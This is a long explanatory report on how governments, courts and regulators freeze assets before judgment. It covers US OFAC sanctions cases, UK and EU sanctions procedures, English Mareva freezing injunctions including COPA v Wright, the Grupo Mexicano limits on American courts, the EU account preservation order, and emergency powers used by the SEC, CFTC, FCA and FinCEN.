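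Kamaluddin Nabizada's case shows how hard it is to win. OFAC designated him in May 2022 for helping Iran's Qods Force, a branch of the Revolutionary Guards, sell oil. Its press release also mentioned a company he had once managed, a diplomatic post in Moscow and a fraud at Kabul Bank. Nabizada disputed all three points, but OFAC replied that it had based its decision on the oil sales and not on any of them.

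In *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026), republished by LAW.co, Judge Amir Ali upheld the designation on 26 August. He had read the secret file in private, as IEEPA allows, and found that it contained substantial evidence about the oil. He also refused to infer from the disputed press release that the government's account was unreliable. Nabizada never saw much of the evidence that mattered to the ruling, though he had been able to contest the statements that did not affect it.

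Samark Lopez Bello, a Venezuelan and Italian businessman who had lived in Florida, raised a different objection. In February 2017 OFAC listed Venezuela's vice president, Tareck El Aissami, as a major drug trafficker, and the same day it listed Lopez Bello for assisting him. Lopez Bello argued that he could not have known it was forbidden to help someone who was not yet on the list. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, answered in *Lopez Bello v. Gacki* (2024) that if OFAC had to list the principal first, his helpers would have time to empty their accounts. The case arose under a separate drug-trafficking law, which the court treated as closely comparable to IEEPA.

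A freeze can also lead to permanent loss, as it did for Lopez Bello. People with court judgments against the Colombian guerrilla group FARC used OFAC's findings about him to collect from some of his blocked property. He was later indicted for breaching the sanctions and is a fugitive.

### The due-process objection and the government's reply

The Fifth Amendment requires due process, normally notice and a hearing, before the government deprives anyone of property. Critics object that a designation takes effect before any hearing, and that the hearing may never come. Boyle notes that a listed person can petition OFAC for removal, but OFAC need not grant a meeting and has no deadline for deciding. An American on the list can't legally earn wages or pay rent without OFAC's permission. Even hiring a lawyer may require a licence. KindHearts' lawyers asked for $46,000 of its own money for legal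 fees, and OFAC released $27,040, a decision Carr found arbitrary.

The government replies that a warning would give the owner time to move the money, the same reason courts accept for seizing other movable property before a hearing. It also has to protect informants and intelligence methods. The D.C. Circuit weighed these interests against Lopez Bello's using a standard test of the harm to the owner, the risk of a mistake and the government's needs. It accepted that the harm was "dire" and that secret evidence made mistakes more likely, but held that a redacted file and a short unclassified summary had given him enough information to respond. A listed person can also ask to be removed from the list as often as they like.

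The argument about speed is convincing for the first day of a freeze, but it doesn't explain long delays once the money is frozen. KindHearts waited 13 months for an answer to a letter, and Nabizada waited about 17 months for a decision on his petition. Secrecy may justify withholding some documents, but it doesn't require OFAC to take so long to respond.

Chachko considers the American procedures compatible in principle with international human rights law, and notes that OFAC says it removes hundreds of people and organizations each year. Boyle's figures for 2019 show 785 additions, counting ships and aircraft, but only 101 removals. The figures don't measure how many of the listings were mistakes.

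### Britain's urgent procedure and Europe's unanimity

Under Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a minister can designate a person if there are reasonable grounds to suspect their involvement in the conduct that the sanctions target. Police need the same level of proof for an account freezing order, but the minister does not have to apply to a magistrate.

Parliament added an urgent procedure in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. It lets the minister skip the suspicion test, but only if the United States, the European Union, Canada or Australia has already sanctioned the person and the minister considers urgent action to be in the public interest. The listing ends after 56 days unless the minister certifies that the ordinary test is met or extends the urgent listing for another 56 days. Britain can therefore copy an ally's freeze before gathering its own evidence,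 but the minister must certify that the ordinary test is met within 16 weeks to keep the freeze in place. An American block pending investigation has no such time limit.

All member states must agree before the European Union can list anyone, so one government can delay or prevent a freeze. EU institutions give the target notice and reasons at the time of the listing, not before. The EU's courts accept this because an earlier warning could make the freeze useless. They are stricter about what happens after the listing, largely because of a case brought by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman.

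A UN committee put Kadi on its al-Qaida list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets to comply. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because he had not been told the evidence against him or given a proper chance to answer it. It held that the EU had to respect his rights even when carrying out UN sanctions. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure before Kadi could move his money. The EU relisted him, and he won again in 2013.

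The second judgment allowed the EU to rely on secret evidence, but required it to disclose a summary where it needed that evidence to justify the listing. EU courts have since handled hundreds of sanctions cases and annulled dozens of listings, according to Chachko. Kadi also sued in Washington, where a federal court dismissed his case after OFAC gave him a 20-page statement of reasons. Judges in both places let governments freeze assets first, but the European judges examined the evidence more closely afterwards.

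### Who can be named, and the need for a foreign interest

IEEPA has two foreign requirements. The threat behind the emergency must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and a foreign country or foreign national must have "any interest" in the property. The 1917 act used almost the same words for the property requirement, as the U.S. Code shows. But the target can be American, and Boyle counted dozens of US citizens and organisations on the list.

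The Magnitsky regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", so a foreigner doesn't need to hold legal title. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago let OFAC freeze an American charity's money because the charity meant to spend it on people abroad. But if an American steals from another American and keeps the proceeds in an Ohio bank for personal use, OFAC cannot block the account under IEEPA unless a foreigner has an interest in it. If nobody knows who controls an account, officials may struggle to show that the controller is foreign.

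Sanctions also require someone to designate. The 2001 terrorism order, as the Ohio court noted, defines "persons" as individuals or entities. The Magnitsky regulations define an "entity" as a "partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup, or other organization". The words "group" and "other organization" can cover a gang that never registered as a company. The definition does not mention software, which became important in 2022, when OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program for hiding crypto payments.

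This requirement also applies to OFAC's orders against specific property. OFAC can identify one account without freezing everything the owner has, but the rule still describes the account as the property of a person whom OFAC has listed, is investigating or could designate.

### Wallet addresses as identifiers

In November 2018 OFAC published wallet addresses on its sanctions list for the first time. They belonged to two Iranians whom it accused of helping hackers exchange bitcoin ransoms. OFAC used the addresses as it uses passport numbers and dates of birth, to help companies recognise a listed person's property.

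The North Korea designations of October 2026 follow this format. They list addresses for three of the ten people: Boykov, another Russian called Vitold Obertas, and Kim Ki Hyok, who leads a group of North Korean computer workers in Russia. The entries contain eight different addresses on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains. One appears under both Boykov and Obertas, which suggests OFAC thinks the two men shared a wallet or each had some interest in its contents.

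Press accounts of the amounts differ slightly. Newsroom America reports nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency conversions by Obertas since January 2025 and at least $1.25 million in other currency transactions. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) puts Obertas's cryptocurrency total at $3.5 million or more. Australia and the European Union also imposed North Korea-related sanctions that month, according to *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times.

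An exchange can screen for an address more easily than for a name, because an address either matches a listed one or doesn't. If Boykov sends tokens from a listed address to an American exchange, the exchange has to block them when they arrive.

The listing does not lock the wallet, so anyone with the private key can still send tokens to a foreign exchange that ignores American sanctions. The owner can also create a new address in seconds and move the tokens there. The designation still covers them, since it applies to all of the person's property within American jurisdiction, but an exchange may accept them if nobody has yet traced the new address to a name on the list.

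## Freezing injunctions granted without notice, from 1975

A freezing injunction is a court order in a private lawsuit that forbids a defendant to dispose of assets before judgment. It lets a claimant freeze money before proving the case, as governments do. The claimant must persuade a judge first and promise to compensate the defendant if the court later finds that it should not have granted the order. English judges created the remedy in 1975, in two shipping cases a month apart.

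### Two ships and two London bank accounts

In *Nippon Yusen Kaisha v Karageorgis*, a shipping company had let a ship to charterers who owed it a large sum. The company could not find them but had evidence that they kept money in a London bank. *The Big Freeze* (Foxton, 2024), a history of the freezing injunction by a judge of London's Commercial Court, reports that on 20 May 1975 the company's barrister asked Mr Justice Donaldson to stop the charterers from taking the money abroad. Donaldson refused. Two days later the Court of Appeal granted the injunction in a very short judgment. Lord Denning, who presided, acknowledged that English courts had never restrained a defendant's assets before judgment, but he noted that courts on the continent did so, and he thought it was time for English practice to change.

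Nobody had told the judges about *Lister v Stubbs*, an 1890 decision that seemed to forbid such an order. In that case, Lord Justice Cotton said he knew of no case in which a court had made a defendant give security for a debt before judgment, even if the claimant would very probably win. A colleague warned that stretching the law that far would do "very great mischief".

The question came up again in June. The owners of a ship called the *Mareva* had let it out for $3,850 a day, payable half-monthly in advance. The charterers sublet it to carry fertiliser to India, and the Indian High Commission paid £174,000 into the charterers' London account. The charterers paid the owners two instalments of hire, missed the third and telexed that they had to stop trading. The ship was already past Cape Town. Its owners would have to finish the voyage unpaid, while the charterers could spend the £174,000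 or send it abroad.

Donaldson thought *Lister* bound him, but he froze the account until 5 p.m. on 23 June so that the appeal judges could decide. That day the Court of Appeal extended the freeze until judgment in *Mareva Compania Naviera SA v International Bulkcarriers SA* (1975). Denning relied on a statute that let judges grant an injunction whenever it was "just or convenient", and reasoned that a creditor has a right worth protecting even before proving the debt in court. The other two judges were more cautious because nobody had appeared for the charterers. Lord Justice Roskill recalled that the Commercial Court had consistently refused such orders. He preferred the narrower reason that the contract might give the owners a claim over the money from the sublet.

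Denning later called the order "the greatest piece of judicial law reform in my time". By 1979 the courts were receiving about 20 applications a month and granting almost all of them.

### What the applicant must prove

The applicant needs a claim for money and a "good arguable case" that it will succeed. A 1983 judgment defined this as "more than barely capable of serious argument". In *Dos Santos v Unitel* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that the "good arguable case" test is the same as the ordinary test for temporary injunctions, "a serious issue to be tried". Lord Justice Popplewell saw no logic in using a stricter test of the merits to control such an intrusive order, since the other conditions and safeguards could control it. Foxton questions this, because the trial judge can undo most temporary injunctions but does not revisit a freezing order.

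The applicant must also give the judge reason to think that the defendant has assets to freeze. The standard order covers property that the defendant can deal with as if it were their own, including property that someone else holds on the defendant's instructions. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court applied an order that used the Commercial Court's wording to a loan that the defendant could draw on and spend as he wished.

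Next, the applicant has to show a real risk of dissipation, meaning that the defendant will move, hide or spend assets without good reason and leave a judgment unpaid. The judge assesses the risk objectively, so the applicant need not prove that the defendant plans to cheat. Ordinary spending doesn't count as dissipation. The High Court of Justice explained in *Lubin Betancourt Reyes v Persons Unknown* (2021), a case about $109,395 in stolen stablecoins, that an accusation of fraud isn't enough by itself to show the risk. The judge found a real risk in that case because the thieves had quickly moved the tokens from one wallet to two others.

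Finally, the judge must find that the order is just in all the circumstances. In *Reyes* the judge was only "just about satisfied" of this, because the sum was small for a worldwide freeze. Nobody knew who the thieves were, but English courts can grant freezing injunctions against unnamed defendants.

### The duties of an applicant heard alone

An applicant who goes to the judge without notice has to present the defendant's case as well as its own, a duty called full and frank disclosure. It must disclose facts that hurt its case and any arguments the defendant would probably have raised. Judges have cancelled freezing orders because applicants left something important out. Foxton complains that some lawyers now list so many points that the judge can't absorb them, and he compares these lists to American drug advertisements that mention death among minor side effects.

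The applicant also gives an undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to compensate the defendant if the judge later decides that the order caused loss and that the applicant should pay for it. The judge may ask for security for the promise, such as a bank guarantee. The judge then sets an early second hearing, called the return date, when the defendant can oppose the freeze.

By then the defendant may already have had to disclose all their assets, because the standard order requires a sworn statement of each asset's value, location and details. In the 1980s judges rarely demanded this at the first hearing. Foxton counts the requirement among the most intrusive parts of the order, because the claimant can't unlearn the information if the court later cancels the freeze.

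### Notice to banks, and assets abroad

A freezing injunction is a command to the defendant and doesn't give the claimant priority over other creditors. Because the defendant may well ignore it, the claimant's lawyers send copies to the defendant's banks as quickly as they can. The standard order warns that anyone who knows about it and helps or permits the defendant to break it may be in contempt of court. The penalties include fines and prison. A London bank that receives a copy therefore has to stop payments out of the defendant's account, even though nobody has sued the bank.

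A freezing order takes practical effect at a bank when the bank learns of it, which may be some time after the judge makes it. The applicant must cover the expenses that the order causes banks and other outsiders, as the American law firm Kilpatrick notes in *The Second Circuit Extends Grupo Mexicano to Bar Pre-judgment Asset Freezes*. But the claimant can't sue a bank for negligently letting frozen money leave an account. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided this in 2006 in a case against Barclays.

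The early orders covered only assets in England. By about 1990 judges were also freezing assets abroad, and applicants in the Commercial Court now ask for a worldwide order by default. A judge can freeze foreign assets because the order controls the defendant's conduct, wherever the property is. If the defendant is in London, the judge can punish them for emptying an account in Singapore.

The judge has no such power over a Singapore bank with no presence in England. The standard worldwide order does not bind third parties abroad until a local court enforces it or declares it enforceable. A bank that has an English office and receives written notice there must prevent breaches at its foreign branches if it can, but it may still do what it reasonably believes the local law or its contract with the customer requires. A claimant with a worldwide order may need a separate order from a court in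 each country where the defendant banks, and must first ask the English court for permission to enforce the worldwide order there.

### Freezing assets for a lawsuit in another country

For decades, English courts would generally freeze assets only if they could also decide the underlying claim. The rule came from *The Siskina*, a House of Lords case from the late 1970s. Parliament made an exception for foreign lawsuits in 1982. The British Virgin Islands, where many companies are registered to hold assets for foreign owners, had no equivalent statute.

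Convoy Collateral planned to sue a Dr Cho in Hong Kong. Cho was a director and shareholder of Broad Idea, a British Virgin Islands company. In February 2018 a court in the islands froze certain assets of Cho and Broad Idea after a hearing without notice, according to the Privy Council's judgment in *Convoy Collateral Ltd (Appellant) v Broad Idea (Respondent) (British Virgin Islands)*. The court later cancelled the order against Cho because it had no jurisdiction over him, but continued a freeze against Broad Idea, which Convoy had not sued anywhere. The islands' appeal court ruled for Broad Idea.

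The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some British territories and Commonwealth countries, decided the case in October 2021. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that Convoy lost because it could not justify a freeze on the facts. But the judges also held by 4 to 3 that *The Siskina* was wrong, according to Maples' *A Black Swan Event* (2023). Lord Leggatt reasoned that a freezing order exists to protect the enforcement of a future judgment, so it should not matter which country's court will give that judgment, provided the local court could enforce it against the assets. On this view, a court can also freeze the property of someone the claimant has not sued, if a judgment against the real defendant could be enforced against that property.

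This wider reasoning was not strictly binding, as Macfarlanes' *Freezing injunctions in the Caribbean* notes, but the English Court of Appeal accepted it in 2022. The Privy Council's ruling surprised European lawyers less than English ones. In most continental systems, the presence of assets is itself a natural reason for a local court to freeze them, according to *Privy Council Overrules The Siskina* (2021), a commentary by EAPIL, an association of private international law scholars.

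The court still needs power over the person it restrains. It has that power over anyone it can serve with papers locally, but it needs a rule that permits service on a defendant abroad. The Privy Council left in place the old view that the usual rule for serving injunction claims abroad does not cover a claim for a freeze alone.

### Craig Wright's £6 million

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed for years to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, sued him in London to establish that he was not. At the end of the trial, on 14 March 2024, Mr Justice Mellor announced that COPA had won. The loser of an English case normally pays most of the winner's legal costs, and COPA's came to £6.7 million.

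Four days later Wright notified the British companies register that he had transferred his shares in RCJBR Holding to a company in Singapore. Based on RCJBR's filings, COPA said the assets might be worth up to £20 million. It applied on 25 March for a worldwide freeze and emailed Wright's lawyers at 6.35 p.m. on 26 March, the evening before the hearing. The High Court of Justice's *COPA v Wright* (2024) records that COPA gave such short notice because it feared he would use any extra time to move more assets. Wright's barrister attended but could say little about the application, so COPA accepted the duties of an applicant heard alone.

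COPA's evidence of dissipation began with Wright's dishonesty, since Mellor had already concluded that he forged documents "on a grand scale" and lied repeatedly in court. Besides the share transfer, COPA showed that:

- a Florida court had held him in contempt on 15 March for failing to disclose his assets;
- he owed $140 million under an unpaid American judgment;
- he had testified to hiding assets when he faced large legal costs in Australia;
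- he had moved assets in another case after seeing a confidential draft of the judgment;
- he had boasted, "I've made myself untouchable."

COPA also had to present the arguments against its own application. It told the judge that Wright had paid earlier costs orders in the litigation, and that its own delay since 14 March might suggest that the danger was not real. Mellor accepted that COPA had needed the time to prepare. COPA cited an earlier judge, who had said that a court should still freeze a defendant's remaining assets after some have gone, even if very little may be left.

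Mellor froze £6 million of Wright's assets worldwide. COPA had asked for £6,200,966.82, its total costs less 7.5%. It backed its undertaking with a £1.9 million guarantee from Barclays. Wright had to list his assets by 5 April and swear to the list by 10 April. The return date was 12 April.

The freeze came two days after COPA applied, but nine days after Wright reported the share transfer. Someone with tokens in a private wallet could have emptied it well within those nine days. The case was also unusually easy because the judge had already heard the whole trial, whereas most applicants have to predict how their claim will turn out.

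### Why American federal courts refuse

A claimant with the same fears would usually fail in an American federal court. In 1997 Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, a Mexican construction group, missed an interest payment on $250 million of notes. Investment funds that held about $75 million of the notes believed the company was giving its last valuable asset, a right to government toll-road notes, to its Mexican creditors. The funds sued in New York on 12 December, and the judge issued a temporary restraining order the same day. Eleven days later he replaced it with an injunction that was to last until judgment.

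In *Grupo Mexicano De Desarrollo, S.A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc* (1999), the US Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that the trial judge had no power to freeze the debtor's assets before judgment. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion started from the powers of the English Court of Chancery in 1789, when Congress set up the federal courts. That court would not restrain a debtor's use of property until a creditor had a judgment. Scalia treated the *Mareva* decision as a dramatic break with the past, and held that only Congress could make such a large change in America. He also worried that creditors would "engage in a race to the courthouse" and drive a struggling company out of business, according to Oyez's case summary, *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S. A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc*.

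Ginsburg (1999), dissenting in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S. A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc*, argued that earlier judges may not have needed such orders because wealth moved slowly, but that debtors could now send assets abroad almost instantly. The company had admitted that without the injunction it would have had nothing left to pay the judgment. Ginsburg's argument has become stronger as transfers have become faster, but the majority held that any change in the law should come from Congress, which has not created a general power to grant these orders.

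A federal judge can still freeze assets if a statute allows it, which is how financial regulators obtain their freezes. The other exceptions cover a creditor with a lien (a legal claim over particular property as security) and a claimant who seeks the return of specific property. A fraud victim who traces stolen money to an account can ask for that money back and may get it frozen, but a lender who wants damages for an unpaid loan can't get a freeze. Kilpatrick reports that the federal appeals court in New York applied this distinction in 2026, in *Leadenhall Capital Partners v. Advantage Capital Holdings*, when it refused to let a lender freeze the assets of companies that had guaranteed a loan.

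Creditors have some alternatives. State laws may allow attachment, in which a court officer takes control of property before judgment, and federal courts can use those procedures. The law firm Simpson Thacher pointed out that creditors can also join together to force an American debtor into bankruptcy, which stops the debtor from paying favoured creditors.

When an exception applies, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits the order to 14 days, the same limit as for a restraining order in a forfeiture case. An extension can add only another 14 days unless the defendant agrees to more. A longer freeze requires a preliminary injunction, which the judge can grant only after the defendant has notice. An English order has no equivalent fixed limit and can continue until trial if the judge renews it at the return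 date.

### The European order for bank accounts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 655/2014* (2014) created a European Account Preservation Order for cross-border debts. The court must not tell the debtor about the application. It must decide by the end of the tenth working day after receiving a complete application, or the fifth if the creditor already has a judgment. If the court hears the creditor in person, it must decide within five working days of the hearing.

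Before judgment, the creditor must satisfy the court that the claim is likely to succeed, which is a tougher requirement than England's, and that there is a real risk that the debt will be hard to collect. The creditor must normally provide security before the court issues the order. It must also start the main lawsuit within 30 days of applying or 14 days of getting the order, whichever is later.

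Two weeks gives a debtor time to empty an account, and London judges often act faster. But the European order takes effect in other participating member states without a second application to a court there. The bank must carry it out without delay and normally reports within three working days how much it has frozen. The account holder can still use any money above the amount in the order.

The order can freeze only money in bank accounts. A creditor without a judgment must identify the bank, because only creditors with a judgment can ask the authorities to find an account. The application must also name a debtor who can legally sue or be sued. If the order gives no account number and the bank can't be certain which account belongs to the debtor, the bank must not freeze anything.

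### When the frozen defendant wins

In 1982 Donaldson, by then an appeal judge, called the freezing injunction one of the law's two "nuclear weapons". A company may lose its suppliers and its credit within days of a freeze, long before it can clear its name at trial. English orders try to limit this harm by setting a maximum sum and allowing ordinary business spending, living costs and legal fees. These exceptions help a company pay its staff, but a nervous lender may still refuse to renew its loan.

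The undertaking in damages is supposed to cover losses like these, but a defendant who wins at trial may still get nothing. The Court of Appeal said in *Dos Santos* that an order may have been correct when the judge made it even if the claim later fails, and Foxton points out that the undertaking may then be unenforceable. Even when it is enforceable, the defendant can recover only what the claimant is able to pay. In *Reyes* the judge accepted an undertaking capped at the value of the claim. COPA gave a guarantee for less than a third of the sum it had frozen.

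Other legal systems leave similar gaps in the debtor's protection. European Union law makes creditors pay for damage caused by their own fault, but the debtor usually has to prove the fault. In the US case *Grupo Mexicano*, the investment funds claimed $80.9 million and posted a bond of only $50,000.

Since the early years of the remedy, English courts have let applicants who lack money give an undertaking without security. If every applicant had to provide full security, a victim who had lost everything to a fraud could never get a freeze. In a 2024 case, Foxton was willing to make an applicant without money disclose its own assets, so that the defendant could at least see what the undertaking was worth.

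## Emergency powers of financial regulators, from the 1970s

American financial regulators, the agencies that supervise banks, brokers and exchanges, can often get a federal court to freeze money before judgment because Congress has passed statutes that allow it. A creditor usually can't get a federal court to freeze a debtor's money that early. Regulators can use some emergency powers without anyone's approval, mostly against the firms they supervise, but they generally need a judge to freeze a particular suspect's money.

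American bank regulators have had emergency powers since 1966. In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to regulate futures markets and gave it emergency powers. In 1978 the Supreme Court limited how long the Securities and Exchange Commission could suspend trading.

### What regulators can do without a judge

The main powers of this kind come from four American statutes and one set of British regulations.

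| Power | Legal basis | When the regulator can use it | How long it lasts | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading suspension | Securities Exchange Act, section 12(k) | It believes that investors and the public interest need protection | Up to 10 business days | Brokers and exchanges |
| Temporary cease-and-desist order | Federal Deposit Insurance Act, section 8(c) | A bank's conduct is likely to make it insolvent, drain its assets or harm depositors | From delivery until the regulator's case ends, unless a court intervenes | The bank and people connected with it |
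| Futures market emergency order | Commodity Exchange Act, section 8a(9) | It finds an emergency in a futures market | As long as the regulator directs | The exchange |
| Requirement on a firm's authorisation | Electronic Money Regulations 2011, regulation 11(1) | Customers need protection, among other grounds | Until the regulator lifts it | The authorised firm |
| Ban on correspondent accounts | USA PATRIOT Act, section 311 | It has reasonable grounds to find a foreign firm a "primary money laundering concern" | Until the Treasury changes the rule | American financial institutions |

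The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets. Its trading suspensions stop people from buying or selling a company's shares but don't freeze the company's bank accounts. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* lists typical grounds, such as out-of-date accounts, doubtful press releases and signs of manipulation. The agency gives no warning, partly to protect its investigation and partly to avoid harming the company if it decides not to act. Shares on a stock exchange can trade again when the suspension ends. Shares that dealers trade among themselves may not resume trading, because a broker must first review current information about the company, and they may be worthless if no market returns.

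In November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, apparently over false press releases. It then kept the suspension in place for more than a year, despite the ten-day limit, by issuing one ten-day order after another. An investor called Sloan, who owned 13 shares, sued. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not allow the SEC to renew the suspension in this way. The SEC had argued that investors needed time to learn about the manipulation. The Court replied that the agency could publish what it knew at the end of the ten days and let investors decide for themselves.

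Long suspensions have since returned, this time through the exchanges. In September 2025 the SEC suspended trading in QMMM Holdings, a digital marketing company whose shares had risen nearly 1,000% in under three weeks after promotion on social media. By February 2026 it had suspended trading in 14 Asia-based companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026). In nearly every case the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq then halted trading with no end date. Tejal Shah, a former SEC official, thinks the timing suggests that the SEC and the exchanges coordinated. She also points out that the manipulators may have no connection with the company, so it may be unable to fix the problem that keeps its shares frozen.

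Bank regulators can act more directly on a firm's money. If examiners find that a bank is lending its owner large sums that he will never repay, the regulator can order it to stop, but an ordinary order takes effect 30 days after delivery unless the bank consents. In *Public Law 89-695* (1966), the U.S. Congress created a temporary order that binds as soon as the regulator delivers it. LegalFix's *Temporary cease-and-desist order* shows that the regulator can also direct the order at an "institution-affiliated party", which would include the owner. The recipients can ask a federal court to block the order, but they must obey it in the meantime.

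The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. *Chicago Futures Market*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says that in an emergency the CFTC can direct an exchange to do whatever the CFTC considers necessary to restore orderly trading. The CFTC declared emergencies over potatoes in 1976, coffee in 1977 and wheat in 1979. In January 1980, after President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, the CFTC suspended trading in five grain and soybean products for two days. It had not used the power again when the law firm Reed Smith published *A Review of the CFTC's Emergency Powers*, after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

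In *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that judges could not review the CFTC's finding of an emergency. Congress has since allowed limited review by the appeals courts.

### Wirecard's British customers

In June 2020 news broke that €1.9 billion was missing from the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company. Its British subsidiary issued electronic money for prepaid cards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom, immediately told the subsidiary not to pay out customers' money except on their instructions, according to Finextra's *Customer funds frozen at Wirecard UK after FCA steps in*.

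On 26 June, as the parent company was entering insolvency, the FCA went further and, without involving a court, barred the firm from disposing of any assets or funds or carrying on any regulated business. The FCA's *Requirements Have Been Imposed On Wirecard's Authorisation* (2020) sets out these restrictions and the requirement that the firm tell its customers about them.

The FCA wanted to protect customers' money, but the freeze also stopped them from spending it. Someone who relied on a prepaid card for groceries couldn't use it until one minute past midnight on 30 June, when the restriction on business ended, according to the FCA's *Wirecard can resume regulated activity* (2020). The firm still faced limits on where it could keep customers' money and on transfers of its own assets, according to FIN.'s *FCA publish statement on Wirecard* (2020). Lifting only the first restriction made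 sense, because customers could use their cards again while the firm's managers still couldn't strip its assets.

### Cutting Huione off from American banks

Section 311 of the Patriot Act lets the US Treasury cut a foreign firm off from the American banking system without freezing its money. On 1 May 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, proposed to use it against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company. FinCEN accused Huione of laundering money for North Korean hackers and for investment scams run from Southeast Asia.

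FinCEN's final rule, *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (October 2025), forbids American financial institutions from keeping correspondent accounts for Huione. A bank provides a correspondent account to a foreign financial firm so that the firm can make payments through it. American institutions must also check the accounts of other foreign banks for payments those banks pass on for Huione.

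The rule took effect on 17 November, more than six months after the proposal, which gave Huione time to move its business. A sanctions designation would have frozen any property within American reach on the day of publication. In June 2026 FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) proposed extending the rule to another Cambodian company, H-Pay Service, and any "successor entity". The bureau said it was responding to Huione's attempts to get round the ban.

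FinCEN can move faster against firms linked to the fentanyl trade. In June 2025 it issued orders against three Mexican financial institutions under separate statutes, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Which powers reach only licensed firms

The FCA can impose requirements like those it used on Wirecard only on firms it has authorised. American bank regulators can issue cease-and-desist orders only to banks and people connected with them, and the CFTC issues its emergency orders to exchanges. None of these powers covers a thief who has never applied for a licence.

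The SEC can suspend trading in the shares of almost any company, and FinCEN can target foreign firms that no American agency has licensed. But both agencies depend on American brokers or banks to carry out these measures.

### Asking a judge to freeze a suspect's money

To freeze the money of people it doesn't supervise, the SEC sues them in federal court and asks for a temporary restraining order, without notice if necessary. The usual 14-day limit applies. The CFTC can ask for the same kind of order under the Commodity Exchange Act.

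Bank regulators also go to court when they want to freeze someone's personal assets. On 1 November 1993 the Federal Reserve asked a judge in Houston to restrain Daniel De La Garza and his company, DLG Financial. It claimed that he had diverted the proceeds of a sale of promissory notes, and it cited his recent indictment for misapplying an insurance company's assets. The evidence included a sworn declaration from a Federal Reserve official. The judge found a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to prove the violation if nobody answered it, and issued the order immediately, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1994).

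### Unknown traders and an account in Zurich

The SEC can bring such a case even if it doesn't know whom it is suing. On 13 February 2013 someone used a trading account in Zurich to buy call options on the food company H.J. Heinz. A call option gives its owner the right to buy shares at a set price, so its value can rise sharply if the share price jumps. The next day Berkshire Hathaway and 3G Capital announced that they were buying Heinz for $28 billion, and the options gained more than $1.7 million in value.

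On 15 February the SEC filed suit in Manhattan against the "unknown traders" and obtained an emergency order freezing the account, according to the SEC (2013). The freeze came two days after the suspicious trade and one day after the takeover became public.

The evidence was circumstantial. InvestmentNews' *Heinz traders netted 2,000% profit in one day* reports that the traders bought a large number of options on the last day before the announcement, from an account that had not traded Heinz securities in the previous six months. This did not show who had leaked the news, or whether anyone had, but it was enough for a temporary freeze. The traders could not get the money back without coming to court to explain themselves, as an SEC official pointed out at the time, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *SEC Freezes Swiss Accounts Tied to Insider Trading Ahead of Heinz Deal*.

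The SEC doesn't always move so quickly. Chevron announced its bid for the oil company Anadarko on 12 April 2019, and the SEC (2019) announced a freeze on about $2.5 million of suspicious profits 17 days later. The defendants were "One or More Unknown Traders in the Securities of Anadarko Petroleum Corp."

These cases show that a court can freeze the money in an account without knowing whose it is, as long as a broker or bank holds the money. The Heinz options traded on American markets, so the buyer had to go through an American firm, which probably helped the court reach an account in Switzerland. If the trader had held the profits in a private wallet, the SEC would have had no firm to give the order to.

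### Relief defendants

If a suspect has already moved the money to someone else, the regulator can sue the recipient as a relief defendant. A relief defendant holds the proceeds of another person's alleged wrongdoing and has no legitimate claim to them, but is not accused of any wrongdoing.

For example, if a fraudster gives his sister $300,000 of investors' money, the SEC can add her to the lawsuit and ask the judge to freeze the gift. It has to show that the money came from the fraud and that she gave nothing in return, but not that she knew about the fraud. A dealer who sold the fraudster a car at the normal price could keep the payment.

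Naming relief defendants lets a regulator pursue money without proving that everyone who received it did something wrong. But a relief defendant must still be a person or organisation that can be sued.

### False statements in the DEBT Box case

In July 2023 the SEC sued Digital Licensing, a Utah crypto company that did business as DEBT Box. It alleged that the company defrauded investors of nearly $50 million by selling "node licenses", which the SEC considered unregistered securities. At a hearing held without notice to the defendants, the SEC's lawyers told Judge Robert Shelby that the defendants were moving assets overseas. The lawyers cited bank statements and closed accounts, according to Coinlive. Shelby froze the company's assets and appointed a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a business on the court's behalf.

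The law firm Ballard Spahr's *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (2024) describes how such an order immediately halts a company's operations and panics its customers. In September the defendants and relief defendants asked Shelby to cancel the order, arguing that the SEC had misled him. Fortune (2023) reported that by the start of December he had expressed concern that the agency had made "materially false and misleading representations" to get the freeze.

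The SEC's head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, apologised later that month and ordered training for the staff involved. The agency admitted that it had no proof of the overseas transfers. Its lawyers had inferred them from a YouTube video by one of the defendants, according to Fortune (2024). The SEC denied acting in bad faith, and in January 2024 it asked to drop the case while keeping the right to sue again.

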